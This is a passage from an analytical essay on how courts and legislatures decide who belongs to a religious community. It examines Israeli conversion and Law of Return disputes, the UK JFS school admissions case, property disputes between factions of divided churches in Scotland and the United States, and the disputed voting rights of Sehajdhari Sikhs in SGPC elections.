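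Maoz then turned to the population registry with a bill in January 2026 that would have registered converts as Jews only if the state's rabbinical courts recognised their conversions. It lost by 60 votes to 15. The ultra-Orthodox parties again voted in favour. Two other right-wing parties, Religious Zionism and Otzma Yehudit, did not vote for it, according to Israel National News' *Knesset shoots down 'Who is a Jew' bill*, and coalition sources complained that Maoz had brought it forward without a majority. The result may therefore reflect the bill's timing more than the number of members who opposed the idea.

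In May 2026 Simcha Rothman of Religious Zionism introduced a bill to recognize only conversions according to halacha under the Law of Return. He argued that some people who could not otherwise immigrate were seeking out obscure communities abroad with very lax conversions. He told The Media Line that the Chief Rabbinate, not legislators, should decide what halacha requires, just as it decides which food is kosher. Efrat Rayten, an opposition lawmaker, replied that whoever controls the only gate into the Jewish people also controls budgets and jobs. The government postponed its discussion of the bill at the request of Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister.

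Rothman and the Shalit majority both argue that the state is not competent to decide who is a Jew. The judges concluded that the registry should accept what a father declared, while Rothman concludes that the state should accept what the Rabbinate declares. As with the clerk's register, each conclusion needs a further premise about who is competent, and secular and Orthodox Jews disagree about that. The kosher comparison does not supply that premise. It works if "Jew" in the Law of Return is a term of religious law, as "kosher" is, but all the judges in Rufeisen's case denied that.

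Deferring to Orthodox authority would also leave open which Orthodox authority to follow. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Rosanie Michal Reyes, a Filipino caregiver who had converted in 2018 before Ahavat HaGer, a private Orthodox court under Rabbi Haim Amsalem. Both the Interior Ministry and Ahavat HaGer could claim to be applying halacha. In *Supreme Court backs private Orthodox conversions in citizenship dispute*, Stub quotes the rabbi's son and lawyer, according to whom the ministry expected converts to live by strict ultra-Orthodox standards, while Ahavat HaGer accepted more moderate readings of halacha.

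The three judges unanimously held that Ahavat HaGer was a serious Orthodox court that tested the sincerity of its candidates. They also saw no reason to treat it differently from Giyur K'Halacha, a private network that the state already recognised. Israel National News' *Supreme Court orders Israel to recognize private Orthodox conversions* reports that the court's president, Isaac Amit, ended with a passage from the Talmud, also cited by Maimonides, about accepting a determined convert without needless obstacles. A judge of any religion could make the comparison with Giyur K'Halacha. The quotation is less neutral, because it uses the tradition's own texts to support the lenient side, and the two Orthodox camps disagree partly about how to read those texts.

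Rabbi Seth Farber, who founded the recognised network, complained after the ruling that Israel still had no conversion law. Gadi Eisenkot's party had campaigned that year on safeguarding the Law of Return, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Eisenkot's Yashar to safeguard Israel's Law of Return, address olim issues*. But by late November he was trying to form a government with the support of ultra-Orthodox parties, according to Karmel in *Knesset to hold preliminary votes on bills limiting a PM's tenure*. Those parties had voted for both of Maoz's bills.

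### The boy whom JFS turned away

JFS, formerly the Jews' Free School, is a state-funded school in London with more applicants than places. It gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. The office required either an Orthodox conversion or descent in the maternal line from a woman it would recognise as Jewish. The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of E) v The Governing Body of JFS* (2009) concerned a boy known as M, a practising Masorti Jew. The office recognised his father as Jewish but not his mother, who came from an Italian Catholic family and had converted at a non-Orthodox synagogue. It therefore did not recognise M, and the school rejected him. His own religious community regarded him as a Jew, and Cranmer suggests that schools run by the Liberal or Reform movements would have too.

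The father sued under the Race Relations Act 1976. Direct discrimination under the Act means treating someone less favourably because of race or ethnic origin, and a school cannot justify it, even with a good reason. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage. A school can justify such a rule if it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

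Five of the nine judges found direct discrimination. Lord Hope and Lord Walker found only indirect discrimination, which they thought unjustified because JFS had never considered a less harmful policy. Lord Rodger and Lord Brown would have let the policy stand. The school lost seven to two overall, and five to four on the central question of direct discrimination.

That question depended on whom M was compared with. Lord Rodger compared him with a child whose mother had gone through an Orthodox conversion. Such a child might have the same Italian Catholic ancestry as M and would still have had priority, so the obstacle for M seemed to be religious. Lord Hope likewise thought that the possibility of conversion showed that the test was religious. For the majority, Lord Phillips answered that conversion is a heavy burden which falls only on women without the required ancestry. Lady Hale pointed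 out that JFS admitted children who practised any kind of Judaism, another religion or none, as long as they had the right maternal descent. Rufeisen, whom Israel had refused to accept as a Jew, would presumably have had priority at JFS as a boy.

Both comparisons seem sound. As Lord Clarke held, the rule could be religious in origin and ethnic in content. The judges disagreed about whether a breach of the Act depended on what a rule selects for or on why people adopt it. The majority chose the former, so it did not need to examine the Chief Rabbi's motives. The UK Supreme Court added that it did not consider anyone in the case racist in the ordinary sense.

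The Act does not rest on any theory of Judaism, so there is a good case that the ruling was neutral in its justification, but its effects were uneven. Cranmer observes that most Christians believe baptism makes a person a Christian, so a church school can apply its usual test without looking at anyone's ancestry. Lord Rodger protested that the decision discriminated against Jewish schools in comparison with other faith schools.

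Lord Phillips also distinguished two partly overlapping groups of people called Jews. Members of the first share a history and culture, and the man in the street would recognise them as Jewish. Members of the second qualify under the Orthodox maternal rule. Israeli judges had used the popular meaning of "Jew" to exclude a monk with a Jewish mother. On Lord Phillips's description, that meaning seems to include M, whose mother the Chief Rabbi's office did not recognise as Jewish.

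### A test of practice

After losing in the Court of Appeal, JFS replaced its descent rule with a test of religious practice. The Chief Rabbi's guidance named three elements: prayer, voluntary work, and study or education. Schools in effect measured prayer by synagogue attendance, and a child could satisfy the study or education element by having attended a Jewish primary school.

David Frei, an official of the United Synagogue, the main Orthodox body in Britain, objected that Jews have never defined themselves by practice. Cranmer reports that Frei worried about children who are Jewish under halacha but whose families observe little. They had priority under the old rule and could lose their places under a practice test. Measuring prayer by attendance also misses observant Jews who pray at home. The test fits a view of religion in which people show what they are by attending services and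 doing good works. A Christian school could adopt it almost unchanged, but it does not match the Orthodox belief that a Jew who does neither is still fully a Jew.

One could reply that a school can select pupils by practice without ruling on who is a Jew. The Chief Rabbi's office can keep its own list, on which M still does not appear, while the school gives places to children who take part in Jewish life. Frei gave this reply some support when he noted that ultra-Orthodox schools had long used practice as an entry test. Those schools evidently did not conclude that the children they turned away weren't Jews.

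The reply succeeds for a school that aims to teach observant children. It is weaker for JFS, which wanted to teach Judaism to the children whom Orthodoxy regards as Jews, including those from families that don't practise. Lord Rodger thought that, from an Orthodox school's standpoint, teaching other children in place of these would make no sense. The practice test therefore changed JFS's purpose in selecting pupils as well as its method.

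Someone also has to choose which practices count. Attendance at a Masorti synagogue would have to count if the new rule was to help a boy like M. Someone would also have to decide whether to count attendance at a congregation of Messianic Jews, who believe in Jesus and consider themselves Jews. Lord Phillips doubted that the new test would oblige JFS to admit children whom none of the established Jewish movements regarded as Jews. If he was right, admission still depended partly on a list of accepted movements. The test nevertheless helped observant non-Orthodox families at the expense of less observant Orthodox ones. Frei thought that in one sense everyone had lost, since schools of every denomination had to rewrite their criteria.

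### Whether self-identification would have been neutral

The table applies four of the rules to people from these cases, together with a typical child whom the old JFS policy favoured.

| Person | Orthodox rule | Self-identification | Practice | Israel's 1970 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufeisen | Jew | Jew | Not a Jew | Not a Jew |
| Shalit's children | Not Jews | Jews, on their father's claim | Not Jews | Not Jews, but may immigrate |
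| M | Not a Jew | Jew | Jew | Probably a Jew, through his mother's conversion |
| Non-observant child of a mother whom Orthodox rabbis recognise | Jew | Jew if the child claims it | Not a Jew | Jew |

No two columns match. Self-identification is the most inclusive test, and it might seem the natural choice for an outsider who wants to avoid taking sides. Lord Mance's opinion in the JFS case comes closest to arguing for it. He objected to deciding the matter by other people's view of a child's ancestry, which the child may not share, because this gives effect to the school's viewpoint and disregards the child's individuality. Cranmer similarly finds it hard to set aside the claim of a child who practises Judaism and identifies as Jewish.

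But this reasoning gives the individual an authority that Orthodox Judaism denies. In the Orthodox view, a person with no Jewish mother cannot become a Jew just by claiming to be one, and a Jew by birth cannot stop being one by denying it. A rule of self-identification overrides both beliefs. It also conflicts with Reform and Conservative Judaism, which are individualist in some ways but still expect converts to go before rabbis. In the earlier example of nine people, self-identification produced the same list as the broad faction. Here it mainly benefits people whom all three movements reject, such as Messianic Jews with no Jewish parent.

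A defender of self-identification could say that it need not involve any such theory. A census official may accept people's word because most people know whether they are Jews and have little reason to lie. On this view, a person's claim to be Jewish is evidence of membership and does not create it. An Orthodox rabbi could accept that much, just as he might take the word of a stranger who asks to join the prayers.

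The defence fails for disputed members. M would sincerely have called himself a Jew, and the Chief Rabbi's office would still have said he was mistaken. They agreed about the facts of his mother's conversion but disagreed about what those facts meant, so M's honesty could not settle the disagreement. An official who accepts his word is either siding with his movement or treating the individual's own view as decisive.

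A better defence is that Lord Mance was describing how the law should treat a person, not claiming that individuals decide who belongs to Judaism. Someone can consistently believe both that Orthodox rabbis are right about who is a Jew and that a child's schooling should not depend on other people's verdict about his ancestry. This defence works when the benefit has no necessary connection with being Jewish. It is harder to sustain when the state offers something to people *as Jews*, as the Law of Return does, because the state then has to define who counts as a Jew.

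The state could say that it is drawing a boundary for one purpose only. Israel already does this to some extent, since the grandchild clause lets people immigrate without classifying them as Jews. Yet when Maoz tried to abolish the clause, the lawmaker Evgeny Sova objected that the change would mean telling the grandchildren of Jews that they were "not part of the Jewish family", as Sokol reports. Sova treated the right to immigrate as a sign of belonging.

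## Divided churches in court

When a church splits and both factions claim its buildings, a judge has to decide which faction is the church, at least for purposes of ownership. Some judges have chosen the faction that kept the founding doctrine, some the larger faction, and some the faction that the church's highest authority recognised. Many American courts now try to avoid all three rules by reading a church's deeds as they would read anyone else's.

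### The Free Church of Scotland

In 1843 a group of ministers and members left the established Church of Scotland and founded the Free Church of Scotland. They left mainly over lay patronage, the right of landowners and other patrons to choose parish ministers. They still believed that the state should support a national church, which the Free Church called the Establishment Principle. Thomas Chalmers, who presided over the first General Assembly (the church's governing body), told it that they were leaving a corrupt establishment and would gladly return to a pure one. The Free Church also kept the Westminster Confession of 1646, which teaches that God has predestined some people to everlasting life and others to everlasting death.

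Later in the century most of the Free Church wanted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which opposed any established church and was uneasy about predestination. Cranmer, in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, describes how both churches prepared for union by passing acts that reinterpreted the Confession without amending it. The two churches united in 1900. A minority in the Free Church voted against the union and tried to continue the General Assembly by itself, but its members found the gates of the Assembly Hall locked and two policemen in charge.

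The minority sued for the property of the old Free Church, lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases. Six judges heard the appeal, but one died before they had decided it, and a panel of seven heard the case again. On 1 August 1904, the date given in ICLR's *General Assembly of Free Church of Scotland v Lord Overtoun* (1904), the panel found for the minority by five votes to two. Cranmer puts the winners at about thirty congregations. *The Ecclesiastical Situation in Scotland*, an article of January 1905, put what they had won at "a few millions", presumably of pounds.

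Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, based his judgment on the law of trusts, under which one party holds property for a purpose or for somebody else's benefit. People had given money to support a church with certain doctrines. He held that their successors could change their own beliefs but not the purpose of the gift. A court therefore needed to ask only what the trust had originally been for, not whether a doctrine was sound. He compared the founders' documents with the terms of the union and concluded that the united church had abandoned both the Establishment Principle and the Confession's teaching on predestination. In his view, the uniting churches had agreed to keep quiet about their differences rather than resolve them.

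Halsbury's reasoning depended on a view of what makes a church the same church over time. It looks neutral because a judge of any religion can enforce a trust, and Halsbury insisted that calling an association a church did not exempt it from the ordinary rules. But according to a press report of the judgment in Papers Past, he also said that the identity of a religious community must consist in the unity of its doctrines. The majority of the Free Church thought of it as a continuing body whose Assembly could revise its doctrines. Lord Macnaghten agreed with them in his dissent. He asked whether the Free Church had been incapable of growth from birth, and he mocked the idea that donors had relied on Chalmers's address as investors rely on a prospectus. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, pointed out that the church's own model trust deed, adopted by the Assembly in 1851, mentioned possible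 union with other Christian bodies. On his reading, the founding generation had allowed for the union of 1900.

### Why the rule favours those who resist change

A case summary, *Bannatyne v Overtoun*, records that the judges had to decide which group had kept most faithfully to the church's fundamental tenets, not how large each group was. The founding-doctrine rule therefore favours, by design, a faction that resists new doctrine, because a faction that wants one has to depart from an old doctrine and so weakens its claim to the property. If thirty congregations had wanted the union and all the others had refused it, the thirty would have lost.

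The rule does not help every conservative, since a group that adopts a stricter doctrine than the founders held is also departing from them. A court must also decide which doctrines are fundamental. Lord Alverstone, who voted with the majority, accepted that the Assembly could make some changes in doctrine as long as it did not destroy the church's essential principles, so the result depended on which changes the judges thought went that far. Cranmer thinks they decided correctly, because the founders had described their principles in such detail, but he doubts that the rule gives clear answers for other churches. In 2000 the Free Church, the successor of the winning minority, split again after a long quarrel about complaints against one of its professors and the suspension of ministers. Each side claimed to be the church's legitimate successor, and founding doctrine is little help to a judge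 when both sides still profess it.

The 1904 judgment left a small group in possession of a national church's property. A Royal Commission reported in April 1905, and that year Parliament passed the Churches (Scotland) Act, which set up another commission to share the property equitably between the two churches. *Bannatyne v Overtoun*, a summary of an earlier stage of the case, reports that a Scottish court had rejected sharing in 1902. Parliament could accept it because, unlike the judges, it did not have to award everything to whichever side was the Free Church.

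An equitable division appeals to outsiders because they don't have to decide which side is genuine. But for that reason it isn't a membership rule, and it works only for things that people can divide, such as money or a large stock of buildings, and not for a name or a single seat on a council.

### Deference to the highest church body

*Watson v. Jones* (1872) concerned a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville, Kentucky, that had divided over slavery. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to compare the factions' doctrines. It held that if a church has a hierarchy of tribunals, civil courts must accept the decision of the highest one that has ruled on the dispute. The judges reasoned that people who join such a church implicitly consent to its government, and that this consent would mean little if anyone who lost a case could take it to a secular judge. If each congregation governs itself, civil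 courts follow the congregation's own decision, normally that of its majority.

Some state courts nevertheless kept using a test like Halsbury's for almost a century. Georgia's courts presumed that a local church held its property in trust for its denomination, unless the denomination had substantially abandoned its original doctrines. The Supreme Court forbade this test in 1969, in a case about two Georgia congregations. The Pew Research Center explains that the decision based the rule against deciding religious questions on the Constitution, which made the rule binding on state courts as well as federal ones.

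*Serbian Eastern Orthodox Diocese v. Milivojevich* (1976) took deference further. Bishop Milivojevich headed the Serbian Orthodox diocese for the United States and Canada until the mother church removed him and divided the diocese into three. He sued, and an Illinois court ruled for him because it found that the church had broken its own procedures. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that whether a church has followed its own law is itself a religious question that civil courts must leave alone.

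Deference by design favours whichever faction the hierarchy recognises, whatever its size. The justification for deference, like Halsbury's reasoning, avoids theology but depends on a view of what a church is. The judges in *Watson* assumed that people who join a church submit to a government. A dissident can answer that he joined a faith and accepted its bishops only as long as they taught it. Halsbury's judgment supports the dissident, because it treats a gift to a church as a gift to support its doctrines. Neither view is absurd, and the two sides of a schism often disagree about which is right.

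### Reading the deeds as secular documents

The leading decision on the newer method is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), which concerned the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia. In May 1973 its members voted 164 to 94 to leave the Presbyterian Church in the United States, and the majority joined another denomination. The presbytery, the regional body above the congregation, appointed a commission to investigate, and the commission declared that the 94 were the true congregation. The majority took no part in the inquiry and kept the building.

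Under the deference rule the 94 would have won. But the Georgia courts had adopted an approach called neutral principles of law after 1969. They examined the deeds, the state's statutes, the local church's charter and the denomination's constitution for words that created a trust for the denomination. If there were none, the property stayed with whoever held legal title. This method can favour either side. The two congregations in the 1969 case kept their buildings because the judges found no such words. A Methodist congregation later lost its property because the Methodist *Book of Discipline* contained an express trust clause.

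In the Vineville case the Georgia judges again found no trust, so the title belonged to the local church. They still had to say which faction was the local church, and they treated the 164 as that church without giving a reason.

The Supreme Court approved the general method by five votes to four. Justice Harry Blackmun, for the majority, argued that the method relies on ideas of property and trust that judges already understand, so they need not examine doctrine. He added that it suits churches with any kind of government and lets members settle in advance who will keep the property if they divide. He also argued that deference can still involve judges in religious affairs, because they must first find out which body in the church has the final say. When that is unclear, they may have to study the church's government closely.

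Blackmun allowed Georgia to presume that a majority represents a congregation, as long as a church could overcome the presumption, for example by a clause in its charter. He reasoned that one can count a majority without settling any religious question, and nobody disputed who had been an enrolled member of the Vineville church. The formal model of voting on membership took the list of voters as given, and here that list was the church's roll. But the roll depended partly on the hierarchy. Under the denomination's rules, the active roll consisted of people admitted to communion, the congregation's elders could exclude someone from communion, and the presbytery could review the elders' decisions. The 164 could be counted as the majority only because no one above the congregation had removed them from the roll in time.

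Georgia also had a statute under which a church's representatives were the majority of those "who adhere to its organization and doctrines", and members who withdrew gave up their rights in the church. This amounts to a vote of the undisputed members and would probably have given the building to the 94. The 164 did not rely on the statute, and the state's supreme court did not mention it. Since the Georgia judges had never explained why they chose the majority, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to them. If Georgia law used Presbyterian rules to identify the congregation, the judges would have to accept the commission's ruling.

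Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the new method amounted to a rule about evidence. Churches usually describe their government in religious language, and a judge who looks only for the vocabulary of property law will miss it. The Presbyterian constitution gave the presbytery authority over the congregation in all matters but did not express that authority as control of property, so the Georgia courts treated Vineville as if it governed itself. After the members divided over doctrine, the church's own bodies decided against the 164, but the state courts gave the 164 the building. In Powell's view this reversed the church's decision on doctrine, even though no judge had discussed doctrine. He added that the Constitution is there to protect churches from interference by the state, not to spare judges difficult questions of evidence.

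*Church Property Disputes* makes a related objection. When judges exclude religious evidence from a church case, they leave out a kind of evidence they could consider in a dispute within a secular club. Churches are therefore subject to slightly different rules from everyone else, and according to the article these rules may frequently produce unjust results.

Powell is right that ignoring a church's government takes a side in a dispute like the one at Vineville, because it helps people who want to leave a hierarchy that never wrote its authority into a deed. But his alternative, supporting the church's own decision, also takes a side. He wrote that a civil court will always either support or overturn that decision, and he considered supporting it neutral because the members had agreed to the church's government before the dispute. It is hard to call this support neutral when the losing faction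 denies that the agreement covered the case.

### Two winners in Fort Worth

The Episcopal Church, the American church from which several Anglican groups have broken away, has a national General Convention, regional dioceses under bishops, and local congregations. In 1979 it adopted the Dennis Canon, which says that congregations hold their property in trust for the national church and their diocese. The diocese of Fort Worth in Texas joined the church in 1982 and accepted its rules. In 1989 the diocese amended its own rules to deny that the national church had any claim on the property.

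In 2007 and 2008 the conventions of the Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth voted overwhelmingly to leave the Episcopal Church, because they believed it had departed from biblical and historic faith. Those who left remained under Bishop Jack Iker and joined another Anglican province. The Episcopal Church removed Iker from office, recognised those who had stayed in the church as the continuing diocese, and sued. A corporation held the property in trust for congregations belonging to the Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth, so the central question was which faction was that diocese.

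In the Fort Worth dispute, the trial court first used deference and ruled for the Episcopal Church. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered it to use neutral principles instead, and the trial court then ruled for the faction that had left. An intermediate court largely reversed this second ruling, but the Supreme Court of Texas restored it in May 2020 in *The Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth v. The Episcopal Church*.

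The Texas judges reasoned that the diocese was an association under state law and that an association's documents determine who controls it. The diocese's documents let a majority of its convention amend them and elect the bishop. Neither those documents nor the national church's rules barred a diocese from leaving or required the national church to approve an amendment. The judges therefore held that the votes of 2007 and 2008 were valid and that the majority was still the diocese. They held that the Serbian case was different because the church's documents there gave control of the property to a bishop whom the mother church chose.

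The Episcopal Church replied that only individuals could leave. It argued that everyone who voted to withdraw had immediately lost office and good standing, so the members who stayed were the diocese. This resembles the purge in Kasher's procedure, where strict members remove a dissenter from their lists and he no longer counts. The judges agreed that the national church could decide who was in good standing and which faction was the true diocese loyal to it. But they said those decisions did not settle who owned the property.

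The Texas Supreme Court in effect gave "diocese" a religious meaning and a legal one, and left the religious meaning to the national church. Its judgment shows how hard it is to keep the two apart. The court reinstated a trial court order that forbids the Episcopal Church's clergy and leaders to act as "The Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth", so of the two groups, only the one that left the Episcopal Church can use that name.

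The table compares the three splits under each rule.

| Split | Founding doctrine | Larger side | Highest church body | Deeds and charters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Church, 1900 | Those who refused the union | Those who united | Those who united, since they controlled the Assembly | Unclear, because the model deed mentioned union with other bodies |
| Vineville, 1973 | American courts may not decide | The 164 who left | The 94 who stayed | The local church, and then the 164 if a majority represents it |
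| Fort Worth, 2007–2008 | American courts may not decide, and each side accused the other of breaking faith | Those who left | Those who stayed | Those who left |

In both American rows, the deeds favor the larger side. This happens when the documents create no binding trust for the denomination and a majority controls the local body. The Methodist case shows that the method does not always produce this result.

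The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Fort Worth case on 22 February 2021. The petitioners had asked whether courts must enforce trusts written into a church's governing documents and whether neutral principles are constitutional. The Episcopal Church's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2014) had already raised much the same questions. Declining a case does not decide its merits, so courts remained divided. SCOTUSblog's *Episcopal Church v. Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth* reports that some courts enforce such trusts, while others hold that state law can make them unenforceable. Most states used neutral principles by 2020, according to the Texas judges. Even so, a denomination could use the same trust clause everywhere and keep its buildings in one state but lose them in another.

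### Can a church draft its way out?

Blackmun's main answer to the charge of bias was that no result is fixed in advance. At any time before a dispute, a church can amend its deeds, its charter or the denomination's constitution to say who keeps the property, and he thought the burden of doing so would be minimal. If so, neutral principles are only a default, and a church that wants its bishops to make the final decision can say so in terms a judge will enforce.

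In theory, a church could also avoid the founding-doctrine rule through the wording of its trust deed. Halsbury relied on an older opinion by Lord Eldon, who said that a court would follow a deed that provided for a schism. Only if the deed was silent would the court protect those who had kept to the original principles. Lindley thought the Free Church had avoided the rule with the words about union in its model deed. Alverstone strongly disagreed, holding that those words did not let the Assembly transfer funds to a body that rejected the church's fundamental principles.

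The Episcopal Church also had a clause, the Dennis Canon, which is an express trust of the kind that denominations could write into their constitutions under *Jones v. Wolf*. It failed in Texas because state law makes a trust revocable unless its terms expressly say otherwise. The judges held that, even if the trust was valid, the diocese could revoke it, as it claimed to have done in 1989. They added that the national church had not objected for almost twenty years. Arguably, the Episcopal Church should have made the trust expressly irrevocable, or required its own approval for diocesan amendments as the Serbian church did. But that is a heavier burden than Blackmun suggested, because a national church has to satisfy the trust law of every state where it has buildings. In Texas, where the trust lacked the necessary wording, $100 million of real estate was at stake.

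The reply is weakest for churches whose members made their arrangements before the courts announced the method. The Vineville congregation dates from 1904, when *Watson* was the leading American decision. Its members paid for the building, and those who cared about the denomination could reasonably have assumed that the presbytery's general authority extended to it. Blackmun noted in a footnote that the case raised no claim about retroactive application, because Georgia's courts had clearly announced the method. They had done so in 1969, only four years before the vote. The Texas judges rejected a similar complaint because their state had used essentially the same method since 1909. The diocese of Fort Worth is in any case a poor example of a church without notice, since it was formed three years after *Jones v. Wolf*.

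The leaders of the old Free Church may have written no clause allowing the church to change its doctrine because they thought it didn't need one. The Spectator (1904) supposed that most of them believed, wrongly, that any free church could change its doctrinal statements as it liked.

An older church can still amend its documents once it learns of the rule. Powell warned that the attempt might start the dispute it was meant to prevent. A congregation asked to sign its building over to the denomination will want to know why, and those already thinking of leaving have good reason to refuse.

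The reply also treats a church as a single party that can decide what it wants, which is a problem even when everyone has notice. The method is fairly even-handed between kinds of church, since bishops, presbyteries and independent congregations can all protect their arrangements. It does much less for factions inside one church, because a faction can use the power to draft only if it controls the body that does the drafting. The 94 at Vineville could not have written a trust into the congregation's charter against the votes of the other 164, who could themselves have done little to stop the national assembly from writing one into the denomination's constitution.

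## Who votes in Sikh temple elections

Nobody in the Vineville case disputed who was on the church's roll, so the judges could identify the majority by counting. In elections to run the Sikh temples of Punjab, the factions dispute the roll itself, and have argued for decades about whether Sikhs who cut their hair may vote. These elections therefore test the proposal that members should settle a tradition's boundary by vote.

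The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) runs the Golden Temple in Amritsar and the other historic gurdwaras, or Sikh temples, of Punjab. *Sehajdhari Sikh Federation versus Union of India and Others* (2011), a Punjab and Haryana High Court judgment, recounts that custodians called mahants, some of whom were not Sikhs, had taken control of gurdwaras. Protests, some of them violent, led the provincial legislature to pass the Sikh Gurdwaras Act of 1925. In the judges' view, the Act aimed equally to have Sikhs manage Sikh gurdwaras and to have Sikhs elect the managers. Both aims require officials to have a way of telling who is a Sikh.

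The official text of the *Sikh Gurudwara Act 1925* (India Code, 1925) defines a Sikh as a person who professes the Sikh religion. If anyone questions whether a living person is a Sikh, the answer depends on whether he will declare that he is a Sikh, that he believes in the Guru Granth Sahib (the Sikh scripture) and the Ten Gurus, and that he has no other religion. This test excludes people who consider themselves both Hindu and Sikh, but it sets no requirement about hair.

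Keshdhari Sikhs keep their hair uncut. Amritdhari Sikhs have also been initiated and follow a stricter code. Sehajdhari Sikhs share the beliefs but have not been initiated, and they may cut their hair. According to The Caravan's *The question of Sehajdhari rights is also a question of Sikh identity* (2016), the scholar Kahn Singh Nabha called Sehajdharis an integral part of the Sikhs in his 1930 encyclopaedia. He described their beliefs in nearly the same terms as the Act's declaration.

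### How the Sehajdharis lost the vote

Until 1944 any adult who was a Sikh under the Act could register to vote. That year the Punjab legislature barred people who trimmed their hair or beard, smoked, or drank alcohol, but it exempted Sehajdharis from the rule about hair, which preserved the vote they already had. The same amendment set a stricter test for candidates, which the Punjab and Haryana High Court read as allowing only Amritdharis to stand.

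The 1944 law also defined a *patit*, or lapsed Sikh, as a Keshdhari who trims his hair or beard, or an initiated Sikh who breaks one of four prohibitions. In 1959 the legislature defined a Sehajdhari as someone who performs ceremonies according to Sikh rites, avoids tobacco and halal meat, can recite a particular prayer, and is not a patit. The last condition left it unclear whether a man from a Sikh family who cuts his hair was a Sehajdhari, who could vote, or a patit, who could not.

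The Caravan reports that the SGPC resolved in 2008 that only someone from a non-Sikh family who was adopting the faith could be a Sehajdhari. The SGPC considered anyone born to Sikhs who cut their hair a patit. P. S. Ranu, head of the Sehajdhari Sikh Federation, asked what religion a child of Sikh parents would have if the child chose not to grow their hair. Under the SGPC's reading, being born to Sikhs makes it harder to qualify as a Sehajdhari.

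Between 2000 and 2002 the SGPC passed several resolutions asking the central government to end the Sehajdharis' vote. The government removed the exemption by notification on 8 October 2003. It relied on a 1966 law that divided Punjab into separate states and let the government adjust the rules of bodies that now worked across state borders. The Sehajdhari Sikh Federation challenged the notification, and three High Court judges quashed it on 20 December 2011.

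The judges held that the government could use this power to keep such bodies working but not to change a policy the legislature had chosen. They interpreted it in the same way as a parallel power over the State Electricity Board. The government's files contained little evidence of difficulty in running the SGPC and dealt mostly with its resolutions. The judges left the legislature free to amend the Act, and said they had expressed no view on who is a Sikh, or on whether a Sehajdhari who trims his beard can be one.

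The ruling has a strong claim to being neutral in its justification, since the same reasoning would apply to an electricity board. Its wording is less careful, as the judges called a Sehajdhari a "novice Sikh" and described Amritdharis as having "attained purity". This language resembles the SGPC's view of Sehajdharis as beginners, although the Federation's own petition also described them as on the way to becoming Keshdhari or Amritdhari.

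On 16 March 2016, a day after its introduction, the upper house of India's Parliament passed a bill to remove the exemption, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sikh Gurdwaras (Amendment) Bill, 2016*. The lower house followed more than a month later, and the *Sikh Gurdwaras (Amendment) Act, 2016* received the President's assent on 5 May. Parliament backdated the change to 8 October 2003, so it covered the SGPC election of September 2011, which had taken place without Sehajdhari voters. Parliament left the definition of a Sikh unchanged, so a Sehajdhari who trims his beard can still make the declaration and count as a Sikh under the Act, but he cannot vote.

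The dispute over voting rights also appears to involve the boundary of Sikhism. A speech in Parliament that Grewal quotes described the SGPC's demand as being that "those who are not Sikhs" should not vote. The SGPC may also discuss any matter directly connected with the Sikh religion, so whoever elects it influences what it declares about membership, as it did in 2008. Still, the two questions can be separated, since many organisations have members who cannot vote. Kiranjot Kaur, an SGPC member, told The Caravan that she had canvassed "homes of Sikhs who had cut their hair" in the 1990s, so she evidently regarded them as Sikhs. But she asked what right people who could not keep their own appearance had to decide who ran religious institutions. She gave a more partisan reason too, saying that she and her colleagues had asked themselves, "are these people going to vote for us?"

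### How many people lost the vote

The Tribune reported that opposition MP Ravneet Singh Bittu said in the 2016 debate that 7 million Sikhs would lose the vote. The Caravan gave the same figure for Punjab alone, while India Legal wrote that the bill would exclude half of all eligible Sikhs. According to Sharma (2026), in *एसजीपीसी चुनाव कराने की मांग*, the roll for the 2011 election had about 5.7 million names, 5.27 million of them in Punjab.

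The estimate of 7 million is probably too high. The Caravan put the Sikh population of Punjab at 14 million. Subtracting the registered voters and the 7 million leaves fewer than 2 million for everyone under 21 and every Keshdhari adult who never registered. That is too few, even if the population figure is somewhat low. The estimate may include children, or people who cut their hair but also smoke or drink and so could not have voted. Most of the 7 million had never been entitled to vote under the SGPC's reading of "Sehajdhari". The number of people the amendment excluded therefore depends partly on who counted as a Sehajdhari.

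### An election fifteen years old

The Act requires a general election every five years, but the SGPC has held none since 2011. Hindustan Times' *Gurdwara elections body likely to hold SGPC polls in June* reports that the board elected that year began to function only in 2016, after the home ministry told the Supreme Court that Parliament had amended the Act. That board is still in office because the Act keeps an existing board in place until a new one forms, according to Amar Ujala's *शिरोमणि गुरुद्वारा प्रबंधक कमेटी* (2026).

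Officials received about 5.1 million voter applications from Punjab in 2024. They planned to complete the roll in April 2025 and expected an election that June. The Shiromani Akali Dal, the Sikh party whose leader chooses the SGPC's president, objected that the list contained duplicates and a large number of non-Sikhs, and the election commission allowed more time for objections. So the argument over who was on the roll continued after Parliament removed the Sehajdharis.

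The home ministry did not extend the chief election commissioner's term in August 2025 and had not replaced him by April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *SAD breakaway faction to protest delay in SGPC elections*. In November 2026 Amar Ujala reported that the roll was ready but the post was still vacant. The High Court gave the central government two final weeks to say whom it would appoint. According to the MP Sukhjinder Singh Randhawa in Zee News' *SGPC ਚੋਣਾਂ ਵਿੱਚ 15 ਸਾਲ ਦੀ ਦੇਰੀ ਸਿੱਖ ਸੰਗਤ ਦੇ ਲੋਕਤਾਂਤਰਿਕ ਹੱਕ* (2026), the government had told him that it had appointed a commissioner and that court petitions were causing the delay. It may have meant the commissioner who had since left. There is also a dispute over whether Sikhs in Haryana, which has had its own gurdwara committee since 2014, may still vote for the SGPC.

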